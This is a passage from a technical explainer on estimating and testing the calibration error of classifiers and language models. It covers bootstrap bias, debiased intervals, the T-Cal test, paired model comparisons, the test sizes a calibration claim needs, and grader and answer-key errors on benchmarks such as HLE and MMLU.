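When stated confidences take only a few repeated values, the estimate with one bin per value is too high on average and unclipped V-ECE is too low on average, so the true L1 error lies between their expected values. If both methods give about 0.12, neither bias is likely to be large. If they give 0.08 and 0.01 respectively, most of the apparent miscalibration may be noise. On any one test, both estimates can fall on the same side of the true error, so the range between them is not a confidence interval.

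## Confidence intervals and tests

A 95 per cent confidence interval for calibration error is useful only if its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value, is about 95 per cent. The most common method, the bootstrap, gives lower coverage than this for well-calibrated models.

### The bootstrap near zero

To bootstrap a binned ECE, the evaluator draws $n$ answers at random, with replacement, from the $n$ test answers and recomputes the ECE. She repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results.

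Resampling adds a second layer of noise to the one already in the data. In the worked example with 100 answers in five bins, the plug-in squared error was 0.002, and $\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)$ averaged 0.1755. Each bin holds about 20 answers, so the resampled squared error averages

$$0.002+\frac{0.1755}{20}\approx 0.011.$$

By a normal approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.0016 to 0.029. The observed value lies near the lower end of this interval, and only about one resample in 25 scores below the observed value. A perfectly calibrated model has a true value of 0, but its resampled scores are practically always positive, so a nominal 95 per cent interval has a coverage of about 0.

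Bootstrapping the debiased estimator doesn't solve the problem, because resampling brings back the noise bias. The estimator avoids this bias by never multiplying an answer's error by itself, but a resample contains copies of the same answer, and the estimator multiplies their errors together. In the example, the debiased estimate is −0.0072, but its resampled values average 0.002, the same as the uncorrected estimate.

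The usual theory behind the bootstrap also fails here, because it requires an estimator that changes smoothly with the data and the absolute gap has a corner at 0. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) treats L1 calibration error as a case of this wider problem and smooths the corner to construct intervals that are valid for large samples. The squared gap has no corner, but its slope at 0 is 0, so the normal approximation gives the estimate zero variance when the model is perfectly calibrated. Such a model also has an error of 0, the lowest possible value, so an interval centred on the estimate would extend into impossible negative values.

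The bootstrap works much better when the true error is large compared with the noise in each bin. Suppose a model is overconfident by the same amount on all of 1,000 answers, with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and ten equal-mass bins:

| True error | Average binned ECE | Average after resampling | Typical 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
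| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

The interval for the second model is acceptable, but the one for the first typically misses the true value.

Some bootstrap variants correct for bias. The simplest reflects the resampled distribution around the observed value. In the worked example, this gives a range from −0.025 to 0.0024 for the squared error, or from 0 to 0.0024 after clipping. The interval now contains 0, but it is far too narrow because its upper end is too low. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.02 in these data, with a 95 per cent margin of about 0.08, so the model could easily be overconfident by 0.09 at every confidence level, which would make its squared error 0.008.

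### An interval that allows for both cases

Sun and colleagues derive an interval from the large-sample distribution of the debiased squared estimate, which behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Write $g=c(C)-C$ for the true gap at confidence $C$, and $p_b$ for the confidence in bin $b$. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{2\sum_b p_b^2(1-p_b)^2}\quad\text{(calibrated)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{(miscalibrated)},$$

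where

$$\sigma_1^2=\mathrm{Var}(g^2)+4\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^2\,c(C)\,(1-c(C))\big].$$

Every term in $\sigma_1^2$ contains the gap, so $\sigma_1$ is 0 for a calibrated model. The remaining noise is smaller and shrinks faster as the number of questions grows. With a fixed number of bins, halving the standard deviation takes twice as many questions for a calibrated model and four times as many for a miscalibrated one.

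An evaluator doesn't know which case applies, so the interval has to cover both. At the 90 per cent level, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the debiased squared estimate and replace it with 0 if it is negative. Call the result $T$.
2. Estimate $\sigma_1$ from the observed gaps and accuracies, and set the upper limit at $T+1.645\,\hat\sigma_1/\sqrt n$.
3. Set the lower limit at $T-1.645\,\hat\sigma_1/\sqrt n$ if this is at least $T/2$. Otherwise, use $T-1.28\,\hat\sigma_1/\sqrt n$ or $T/2$, whichever is smaller, but never less than 0.
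4. Include 0 itself only if $T$ is below 1.28 times the standard deviation for a calibrated model.
5. Take square roots of the limits to get an interval for the RMS error.

In the worked example, $T=0$ and $\hat\sigma_1\approx0.041$, so the interval for the squared error runs from 0 to 0.0067, and the interval for the RMS error runs from 0 to about 0.08.

Because the fourth step treats 0 separately, an interval can exclude 0 and still contain every small positive value. This happened with a ResNet-110 image classifier on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. Its estimated RMS error was 1.83 per cent, and its interval ran from just above 0 to 2.86 per cent. Such a result is evidence against perfect calibration, but the true error could be too small to matter.

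A weakness of the upper limit is that it depends on the observed gaps. If they all happened to be 0, $\hat\sigma_1$ would be 0 and the interval would shrink to the single point 0, however short the test.

The proof assumes that the calibration curve has no sudden jumps and that the confidences are spread over the whole possible range. If the curve is Lipschitz, the number of bins $B$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but more slowly than $n$. For a perfectly calibrated model, Sun and colleagues bound the error in the coverage by a constant times $1/\sqrt B+B/n$. The constant is unknown, so simulation is needed to check whether the interval works on a short test.

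### Measured coverage

Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of several models and computed 90 per cent intervals. In the simplest setting, the confidences were uniform and the true RMS error rose in steps from 0 to about 0.29, the error of a model that is right half the time at every confidence. A second setting had skewed confidences, and a third covered the two highest probabilities in a ten-class problem. The July 2026 revision includes tests of 100 and 1,000 answers, with 20 and 50 bins per unit of confidence in the first two settings.

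They compared their interval with the bootstrap and two other general methods, subsampling and HulC. Subsampling recomputes the estimate on smaller random subsets, here of about $\sqrt n$ answers. HulC splits the answers into a few batches and reports the range of the batch estimates. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the range of five batch estimates misses the true value only one time in 16, when all five are too high or all five are too low. But each batch has only a fifth of the answers, which makes the interval wide.

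| Method | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | About 90% or higher in nearly all settings | Shortest |
| Bootstrap | Far below 90% for small errors | Longer, especially for small errors |
| Subsampling | 90% or higher | Longer, especially for small errors |
| Adaptive HulC | 90% or higher | Longer, especially for small errors |

The new interval had valid coverage even with 100 answers. When the researchers varied the number of bins, coverage was too low in only one case, with ten bins and skewed confidences. This case matters for language models because their confidences are usually skewed and evaluators often use ten bins.

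The choice of interval method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, the estimated RMS calibration error was 4.52 per cent. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97 to 11.30 per cent, which suggests miscalibration, but the interval from Sun and colleagues ran from 0 to 8.27 per cent, which does not rule out perfect calibration.

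All of this assumes that the model has not seen the test answers in training. In one experiment, mixing training images into the test set of an overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier lowered the estimated calibration error, and with training images alone it was almost 0. A language model that has memorised a public benchmark could look well calibrated for the same reason.

### Four language models on 100 questions

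Sun and colleagues also applied the method to stated confidence. They asked four open-weight models for an answer and a confidence on the Business Ethics part of MMLU, which has only 100 questions, and used 20 bins. They plot the intervals without printing the limits, but they do report which models were significantly miscalibrated:

| Model | Ordinary binned ECE | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
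| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.26% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.92% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.02% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.20% | No |

They conclude that an ECE of 7 to 14 per cent on so few questions may look like clear evidence of miscalibration when it isn't. This is plausible, since a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would have an average ECE of about 14 per cent with 20 bins and 100 questions.

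Stated confidences are rarely spread evenly, but the formula for the calibrated case assumes that every bin contains answers. That assumption would put the threshold for including 0 at an RMS error of about 0.12. If a model used only three bins, near 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the squared noise would be about a fifth of what the formula assumes. The threshold should then be about 0.05, so the method could miss real miscalibration. The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the doubtful one. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its ECE of 0.139 equals the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy, which would be about three standard errors from 0. An evaluator can avoid the problem by summing only over occupied bins or by simulating the threshold.

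### Testing for perfect calibration by simulation

The earlier simulation of null values, which redraws the outcomes as if the model's confidences were correct, can also be used to test for perfect calibration. The p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one. In the worked example, it is about 0.92. The method works for any calibration score, including the kernel measures, and needs no large-sample theory.

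Bröcker and Smith's *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (2006) used simulated outcomes of this kind to draw consistency bars, which show how far each point on the diagram could be from the diagonal by chance. For 20 answers at 0.55 confidence, a calibrated model gets between 7 and 15 right in about 96 per cent of tests, so the bar runs from 0.35 to 0.75. At 0.95 confidence, it runs from 0.85 to 1. All five points in the worked example lie within their bars. Consistency bars are drawn around the stated confidence, unlike ordinary error bars, which are drawn around the observed accuracy and give a range for the true accuracy.

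With many bins, a few points will fall outside their bars by chance even if the model is calibrated. A single p-value for the whole score avoids this, but the test's power still depends on the choice of bins.

### T-Cal

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, test several numbers of bins instead of choosing one. They compute a debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and compare each result with its own threshold. If any result exceeds its threshold, they reject perfect calibration. To limit false alarms, they divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests.

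Debiasing is essential here because the ordinary binned squared error can be lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated model with the same confidences. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which the miscalibrated model's true success rates are closer to 0 or 1 than its confidences. Its outcomes are therefore less random, which lowers the error by more than the miscalibration raises it.

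How small an error any test can reliably detect depends on the smoothness of the calibration curve. For right-or-wrong answers, the limit is proportional to

$$n^{-2s/(4s+1)},$$

where $s$ measures smoothness. A Lipschitz curve has $s=1$. With $s=1/2$, the gap may change as fast as the square root of the change in confidence.

| Assumption about the curve | Detection limit shrinks as | Questions needed to halve it |
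|---|---|---|
| $s=1/2$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| $s=1$ (Lipschitz) | $n^{-2/5}$ | about 5.7 times as many |
| Fixed shape with a few unknown parameters | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |

T-Cal reaches the limit if the evaluator knows $s$, and comes within a logarithmic factor of it otherwise. If the curve is only known to be continuous, no test is guaranteed to do better than rejecting at random with the same false alarm rate. For any sample size and any test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, there are models with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test misses at least 95 per cent of the time. T-Cal's bound on false alarms holds even if the curve is not smooth.

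In simulations with 2,000 to 10,000 answers, T-Cal missed miscalibration less often than two older tests. One used ordinary binned ECE with a fixed number of bins. The other, which goes back to a 1958 paper by David Cox, fits the curve

$$c(p)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\gamma_0-\gamma_1\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\big)}$$

and tests whether $\gamma_0=0$ and $\gamma_1=1$, the values for perfect calibration. But the simulated models alternated rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence, which is the hardest case for these two tests. For a language model that is overconfident at most levels, Cox's test may well be the more powerful choice, because it has only two parameters to estimate.

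Lee and colleagues also tested image classifiers before and after recalibration. Before recalibration, the test rejected the hypothesis of calibration for all nine models. After isotonic regression, it rejected the hypothesis for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a binned ECE of 0.62 per cent but not for a VGG-19 with 1.13 per cent, although both tests used 8,000 images. The size of an ECE is therefore a poor guide to its statistical significance. A significant error can also be unimportant in practice, since few users would care about an error of 0.62 per cent.

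### When a test finds nothing

The p-value tends to be high when the model is calibrated, but also when the test has few questions. Lee and colleagues note that failing to reject perfect calibration doesn't prove it, but they add that one may treat the model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That advice is too lenient when the test is small. In the worked example, the p-value is 0.92, yet the same 100 answers are compatible with a model that is overconfident by 0.09 at every level of confidence.

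T-Cal can also test whether the error is below a small tolerance instead of exactly 0. This prevents rejections over trivial errors, but good calibration is still the null hypothesis, and a test with few questions will usually fail to reject it. Evidence of good calibration requires an upper confidence limit on the error that is below the size the evaluator considers harmful.

For binned ECE, a cautious upper limit follows from the triangle inequality. If $a_b$ is the true accuracy in bin $b$, then

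$$|a_b-\mathrm{conf}_b|\;\le\;|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b|+|\mathrm{acc}_b-a_b|.$$

Averaged over the bins, the first term on the right is the observed ECE and the second is sampling noise. The evaluator can simulate the noise by drawing new outcomes from the observed accuracies and measuring how much the new accuracies differ from the observed ones. Adding the 95th percentile of the average difference to the observed ECE gives an approximate 95 per cent upper limit, which is about $0.04+0.12=0.16$ in the worked example. The limit is conservative because it assumes that noise reduced the observed gap between confidence and accuracy as much as possible in every bin. It is also unreliable for bins in which every answer is right, because the simulation produces no noise in them.

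The result bounds only the binned error. Without a smoothness assumption, no useful upper bound on the true error can hold for all models with continuous confidences, for the same reason that no estimator can be accurate for all of them. The problem does not arise if each stated confidence has its own bin.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Sun and colleagues do this for two versions of a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100. The interval for the RMS error was 4.26 to 5.99 per cent after temperature scaling, and 6.80 to 8.43 per cent for a version trained with a different loss function. Intervals this far apart are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals are not evidence that two models are equally well calibrated, especially if they answered the same questions. Both models will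 tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, and much of this shared variation cancels when one model's error is subtracted from the other's.

Suppose models A and B answer 500 questions, always with a confidence of 0.9. A gets 375 right and B gets 400, so their calibration errors are 0.15 and 0.10. Both are right on 360 questions and both are wrong on 85, while only A is right on 15 and only B on 40. On each question, A's error minus B's is 0 if both are right or both are wrong, +1 if only B is right and −1 if only A is right. These differences average 0.05, with a standard error of 0.015.

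| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Separate interval for A | 0.112 to 0.188 |
| Separate interval for B | 0.065 to 0.135 |
| Difference, treating the tests as independent | −0.002 to 0.102 |
| Paired difference | 0.021 to 0.079 |

Only the paired calculation shows that B is better calibrated.

The same approach works with many bins. For the squared error, the evaluator computes a value for each answer $i$ of each model, where $g_b$ is the observed gap in that answer's bin:

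$$h_i=2g_b\,(Y_i-C_i)-g_b^2.$$

Sun and colleagues estimate the variance of $h_i$, which they call $\sigma_1^2$. To compare two models, the evaluator subtracts one model's $h_i$ from the other's on every question. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by $\sqrt n$, is the standard error of the difference between the two debiased estimates. If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, she should average the differences within each group and treat the groups as the independent units.

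Pairing removes the variation that two models share but not the bias in their ECE estimates. Noise still inflates the ordinary ECE of the better-calibrated model more, which is why *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that measured improvements in calibration are unreliable. A paired bootstrap of the difference also has this bias, but debiased estimates avoid most of it.

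If both models are almost perfectly calibrated, the values $h_i$ are nearly all noise and the standard error is unreliable. The evaluator can then report an upper limit on each model's calibration error, but she has no sound basis for ranking the models.

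## How many test questions a calibration claim needs

The number of test questions an evaluator needs depends on the claim. About 140 are usually enough to show that a model is overconfident by ten percentage points on average, but showing that its calibration error is below two percentage points can take more than 15,000.

### Overconfidence on average

To show that a model is overconfident on average, an evaluator only needs to subtract the model's accuracy from its mean confidence. This calculation needs no bins, and noise doesn't bias the result because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute value of the difference is a lower bound on the L1 calibration error.

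For a perfectly calibrated model, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}{n}}.$$

If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, or from 0.5 to 1, the margin is $0.80/\sqrt n$. A margin of 0.05 then requires about 260 questions, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 1,600. If a model's confidences are all near 0.95, its outcomes vary less, so a margin of 0.02 requires only about 460.

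A test of 260 questions has a margin of 0.05, but it would miss overconfidence of 0.05 about half the time, because the observed difference is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that overconfidence takes about 540 questions.

### Errors in either direction, and claims of good calibration

A model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others and still have a mean confidence equal to its accuracy. Detecting this requires bins or an alternative estimator, and more questions than comparing mean confidence with accuracy. Showing that the model is well calibrated requires even more questions, because the evaluator has to rule out every calibration error above a stated limit.

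The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of success, assuming confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and ten equal-mass bins. In the middle two columns, the model is overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level, and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent. In the last column, the model is perfectly calibrated, and the evaluator uses the cautious upper limit from the previous section, which adds simulated noise to the observed ECE.

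| Size of error | Detect it from mean confidence minus accuracy | Detect it from the debiased squared error | Show that a calibrated model's binned ECE is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 300 | 670 |
| 0.05 | 540 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 0.02 | 3,300 | 7,000 | 17,000 |

The debiased estimator needs about twice as many questions as the simple difference because it measures errors of either sign in ten separate bins. But it can detect errors that cancel in the average, which the simple difference would miss on a test of any length.

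The last column describes the easiest case for a claim of good calibration, since the model is perfectly calibrated. If the model were overconfident by 0.03 at every confidence level, showing that its ECE is below 0.05 would take about 8,000 questions instead of 2,700. These numbers apply only to the binned error, and a tighter interval could reduce them.

### Using the null value to plan a test

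Most evaluators will go on using ordinary binned ECE, and for them the null value gives a minimum test size. Solving the earlier formula for $n$, with $t$ as the highest null value the evaluator will accept, gives

$$n \approx \frac{2B}{\pi}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{C(1-C)}\big]}{t}\right)^2.$$

With ten bins and evenly spread confidences, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model falls to 0.05 at about 390 questions, 0.02 at 2,450 and 0.01 at 9,800. Using 15 bins raises each question count by half.

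A test set of one of these sizes limits the bias but may still be too small to detect an error as large as the null value. With 390 questions, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.05 and scores above about 0.07 in one test out of twenty. A model that is overconfident by 0.05 at every confidence level averages just under 0.07, so a test with that threshold would miss it about half the time. On the same questions, a test of mean confidence minus accuracy would detect it about two-thirds of the time.

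Skewed confidences lower the null value. If all confidences are near 0.95, the null value with ten equal-mass bins falls to 0.02 at about 760 questions instead of 2,450. But the test may then contain little evidence about the less confident answers. If 5 per cent of answers have a confidence below 0.8, a test of 1,000 questions contains about 50 such answers, and the margin of error for their accuracy can be as large as 0.14, even if the overall ECE is precise. An evaluator who wants a margin of 0.05 for this group might need 7,700 questions, or a test set with extra questions that the model tends to answer with low confidence.

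Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to estimate how small a calibration error a test of a given size can detect. They spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1, gave each simulated model the calibration curve $c(p)=p^d$, and varied $d$ to produce different RMS errors. They recorded how often equal-width binned ECE and their sweep estimator missed the miscalibration at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Detecting an error of 0.02 required more than 10,000 answers. Tests with fewer than 500 answers reliably detected only errors above 0.10. The sweep estimator missed fewer errors than binned ECE, especially on tests with fewer than 10,000 answers.

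These limits depend on both the estimators and the size of the test. Each simulated model was either overconfident at every level ($d>1$) or underconfident at every level ($d<1$), and mean confidence minus accuracy works best in such cases. By the same calculation as in the table, that difference would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.02 error with about 3,900 questions and the 0.10 error with about 150. The comparison is rough because the paper does not define "reliably", but it suggests starting with this difference.

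### What common benchmarks can support

The next table applies these calculations to six tests, again with ten bins and evenly spread confidences. AIME is an American mathematics competition with two 15-question papers a year. GPQA Diamond has four-option, graduate-level science questions. SimpleQA has short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields. The last column shows the average upper limit on binned ECE for a perfectly calibrated model, which is roughly the strongest claim of good calibration the test could support.

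| Test | Questions | Margin for mean confidence minus accuracy | Null value of binned ECE | Upper limit for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| MMLU, Business Ethics | 100 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| SimpleQA | about 4,300 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

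A single year of AIME can reveal only large miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.95 every time gets all 30 questions right in about one test out of five, and it then appears underconfident by 0.05. A calibrated model would average an ECE of 0.07 on GPQA Diamond. MMLU is large enough for a claim about the whole test, but its 57 subjects average about 246 questions each. A calibrated model would average an ECE of 0.063 on a subject of that size, so a ranking of subjects by ECE could be mostly noise.

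Many published ECE values for language models are so high that sampling noise hardly matters. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, HLE and PopQA (a set of questions about obscure people and things). With ten equal-width bins, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 on SimpleQA, from 0.46 to 0.81 on HLE and from 0.28 to 0.47 on PopQA. The highest null value in these 15 cases is about 0.04, so sampling noise alone does not explain the miscalibration in any of them.

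For at least one of their results, binning was unnecessary. When they used agreement among sampled answers as the confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean confidence of 0.835 on SimpleQA and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference is 0.353, with a margin of error of about 0.015. The binned ECE was 0.3525, so nearly all of the measured error was average overconfidence.

The comparisons between models are less reliable. The researchers counted only questions whose sampled answers they could both group and grade. On HLE, this left 1,486 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2,128 for GPT-5.4, and on PopQA it left 499 and 1,997 respectively. If the missing questions were unusually hard or easy, the two models were in effect tested on questions of different difficulty, and a larger sample would not correct for that. When a model did not state its confidence in a readable form, the researchers recorded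 a confidence of 1.0, which raises the ECE of an overconfident model that often fails to follow the format.

Sample size matters more for the smaller errors reported elsewhere. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports an ECE of 0.070 when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, using 842 questions and 15 bins. With the same number of questions and bins, a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would average 0.042 and rarely exceed 0.056, so the miscalibration is probably real, though the figure may be somewhat too high. Claude Fable 5.1's median ECE of 0.073 on text annotation, also with 15 bins, is harder to judge without knowing how many questions each task had. On a task with about 280 questions, such a calibrated model would also average 0.073.

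The weakest evidence comes from the 100 Business Ethics questions in the previous section, on which Sun and colleagues found only one of four models significantly miscalibrated.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known benchmark that reports calibration alongside accuracy. Each model states a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. Scale Labs' public HLE leaderboard uses another model, o3-mini, to compare each answer with the reference answer, and reports RMS calibration error rather than absolute ECE.

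The leaderboard uses the default settings of code by Hendrycks and colleagues but does not list them. The code puts a fixed number of answers in each bin, which *TCSAlgBench* sets to 40. If the leaderboard uses 100 per bin, as in *AugMix*, its 2,500 questions fill 25 bins. A calibrated model would then have an average RMS error of about 0.04 if its confidences were evenly spread, and at most 0.05 however they were spread.

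The leaderboard's calibration errors range from 20 to 89 per cent, so every model with a reported error is miscalibrated on these questions. When the benchmark first appeared, all models had errors above 80 per cent and accuracies below 10 per cent. In the version updated on 17 September 2026, nine of the ten most accurate models have errors between 20 and 57 per cent, and the other has no calibration figure.

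The order of the models is less certain where their calibration errors are close. Scale Labs gives a margin of about two percentage points for the accuracy of the leading models but no margin for calibration error. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount at every confidence level, its calibration error has roughly the same margin as its accuracy. The difference between 20 and 51 per cent is therefore real, but a difference between 38 and 39 per cent could easily be due to chance.

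A low calibration error on HLE also says little about whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, compared each model's error with that of a baseline that kept the answers but replaced the confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidences |
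|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (high, text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

By this measure, o3 was the best calibrated of the four, but it was not significantly better than random. It did better than the others because its confidences were widely spread, which lowered its average confidence on a test where most answers are wrong. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between its confidence and its accuracy.

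The figures in this table are not fully consistent. An RMS error cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, yet for the last three models it is smaller, even allowing for rounding. For o1, the difference is 85 points and the RMS error is 83. The random baselines are also too low. If confidences are random and accuracy is $a$ at every level, the RMS error should be

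$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\big(\tfrac12-a\big)^2},$$

which is 41 per cent for o3, not 36. Both discrepancies would arise if the calculation left the few per cent of answers with the highest confidence out of the sum, but the article does not discuss them. An error of a few points would not change the conclusion that the models are overconfident, although it could matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

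The same model can also be miscalibrated in opposite directions on different tests. On GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, o3 was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 84 per cent and an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. Asking it to explain its confidence reduced its RMS error from 24 to 9 per cent, far more than sampling noise could account for. A calibration claim therefore applies only to one prompt and one kind of question, however many questions the test contains.

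### Wrong answer keys and imperfect graders

The margins above assume that every answer was marked correctly. On HLE, marking errors may matter more than sampling error. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points in accuracy on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

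If the models' confidence stayed the same, those gains would reduce their measured overconfidence by 7 to 10 points, compared with a sampling margin of about 1.6. The actual reduction is uncertain because corrected wording may also change a model's confidence. The correction makes little difference to a model with a calibration error of 80 per cent, but it could account for a large part of an error of 20 per cent. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a cleaned version called HLE-Rolling, which also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

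Grading errors have a similar effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grading model by the share of right answers it accepts, $q_1$, and the share of wrong answers it rejects, $q_0$. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the measured accuracy averages

$$(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

If the grader's error rates do not depend on the model's confidence, the same formula applies at each level of the calibration curve. Suppose $q_0$ and $q_1$ are both 0.95 and the tested model is perfectly calibrated. Its answers at 0.95 confidence have a measured accuracy of 0.905, so the model looks overconfident by 0.045. Its answers at 0.05 confidence have a measured accuracy of 0.095, so it looks underconfident by the same amount. If its confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the apparent calibration error would be 0.025 even with unlimited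 test questions.

An evaluator can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy, but first she has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people check some of the grades, which adds uncertainty. If people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with the same error rates and a true accuracy of 0.5, the corrected accuracy has a margin of about 0.034 even with unlimited test questions. That is twice the sampling margin for HLE in the benchmark table, so checking more grades would help more than adding questions.

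*TCSAlgBench* measures how well a model predicts whether an automated verifier will accept its proof. A low calibration error there would show that the model can predict the verifier's verdicts, which is not quite the same as predicting whether its proofs are correct.

### Related questions

A test with several questions about one passage, or several versions of one problem, contains less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may be confidently wrong on all of them. Let $m$ be the number of questions in each group and $\rho$ the correlation between their residuals $Y-C$. For mean confidence minus accuracy, the effective number of questions is

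$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 2,500 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions is about 1,390. When related questions fall in the same bin, the correlation also raises the null value of binned ECE above what the formula for independent questions gives. The simulation described earlier also treats the questions as independent, so it would understate the null value too.

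### When repeated sampling helps

Running the same questions several times is not equivalent to testing on more questions. Suppose an evaluator runs the 30 AIME problems 16 times and pools the 480 answers. If the residuals of repeated answers to one problem have a correlation of 0.6, the formula above gives an effective number of 48. Even with unlimited runs, it could not exceed 50.

How much it helps to rerun the same questions depends on why the model gets answers wrong. For example, two models might both report a confidence of 0.8 on every question. The first has an 80 per cent chance of solving each question, while the second always solves the same 80 per cent of questions and never solves the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but each new run of the first model is as informative as a new set of questions, while rerunning the second adds nothing.

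Repeated runs can distinguish the two models, which single answers cannot. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the match between confidence and a model's success rate on each individual question "capability calibration". They prove that the expected Brier score has two parts:

$$\text{expected Brier score}=\text{average }(C-\mu)^2+\text{average }\mu(1-\mu),$$

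where $\mu$ is the model's success rate on a question. Both models have an expected Brier score of 0.16. For the first, all of it comes from random variation between runs, so its confidence matches its ability on every question. For the second, all of it comes from the distance between 0.8 and the true success rates of 1 and 0.

This distinction matters to someone deciding how many attempts to allow on each question. Yang and colleagues predicted whether a model would solve a problem from the MATH-500 benchmark at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on whether a single answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

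Measuring $\mu$ from a few runs brings back noise bias. If the true rate is 0.8, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.13, which adds 0.016 to the average squared distance between confidence and success rate. An evaluator can subtract this noise as in a debiased bin. Han and colleagues estimate that repeated sampling would also take about 100 times as much computation on hard reasoning tests.

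### Confidence estimated from samples

Repeated sampling can also provide the confidence score, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. On average, this share overstates the model's probability of giving that answer, because an answer is more likely to be the most common when it happens to appear more often than usual.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers to a question half the time. In ten samples, the more common answer has an average share of 0.62, although its true probability is 0.50. With 50 samples, the average share is about 0.56. Asking more questions does not reduce this bias.

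Wang and colleagues remove it by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. In their experiments, with 50 samples per question, this lowered the binned ECE in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.006 to 0.020, and a paired bootstrap supported the reduction in 11 of them. The reductions are small compared with the errors, but on HLE and SimpleQA they are about as large as the null value.

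But separate halves do not remove the noise from the confidence. If the chosen answer to each question has a true probability of 0.5, an evaluator who measures its share in ten new samples might get 0.3 on one question and 0.7 on another. If half of the chosen answers are right at every confidence level, the confidence is correct on average, but its calibration error is about 0.12. That is a real error in the ten-sample confidence, although the model's underlying probabilities may be well calibrated. Because this error depends on the number of samples, someone who uses 50 should not expect the calibration error published for ten.

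### What a calibration report should state

Accuracy belongs next to any calibration score. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that gets every question wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0. A report that allows readers to check its claim would include:

- the model, the prompt and the source of the confidence, with the number of samples if it comes from repeated answers
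- the number of questions, any groups of related questions, and the number of answers left out or given a substitute confidence
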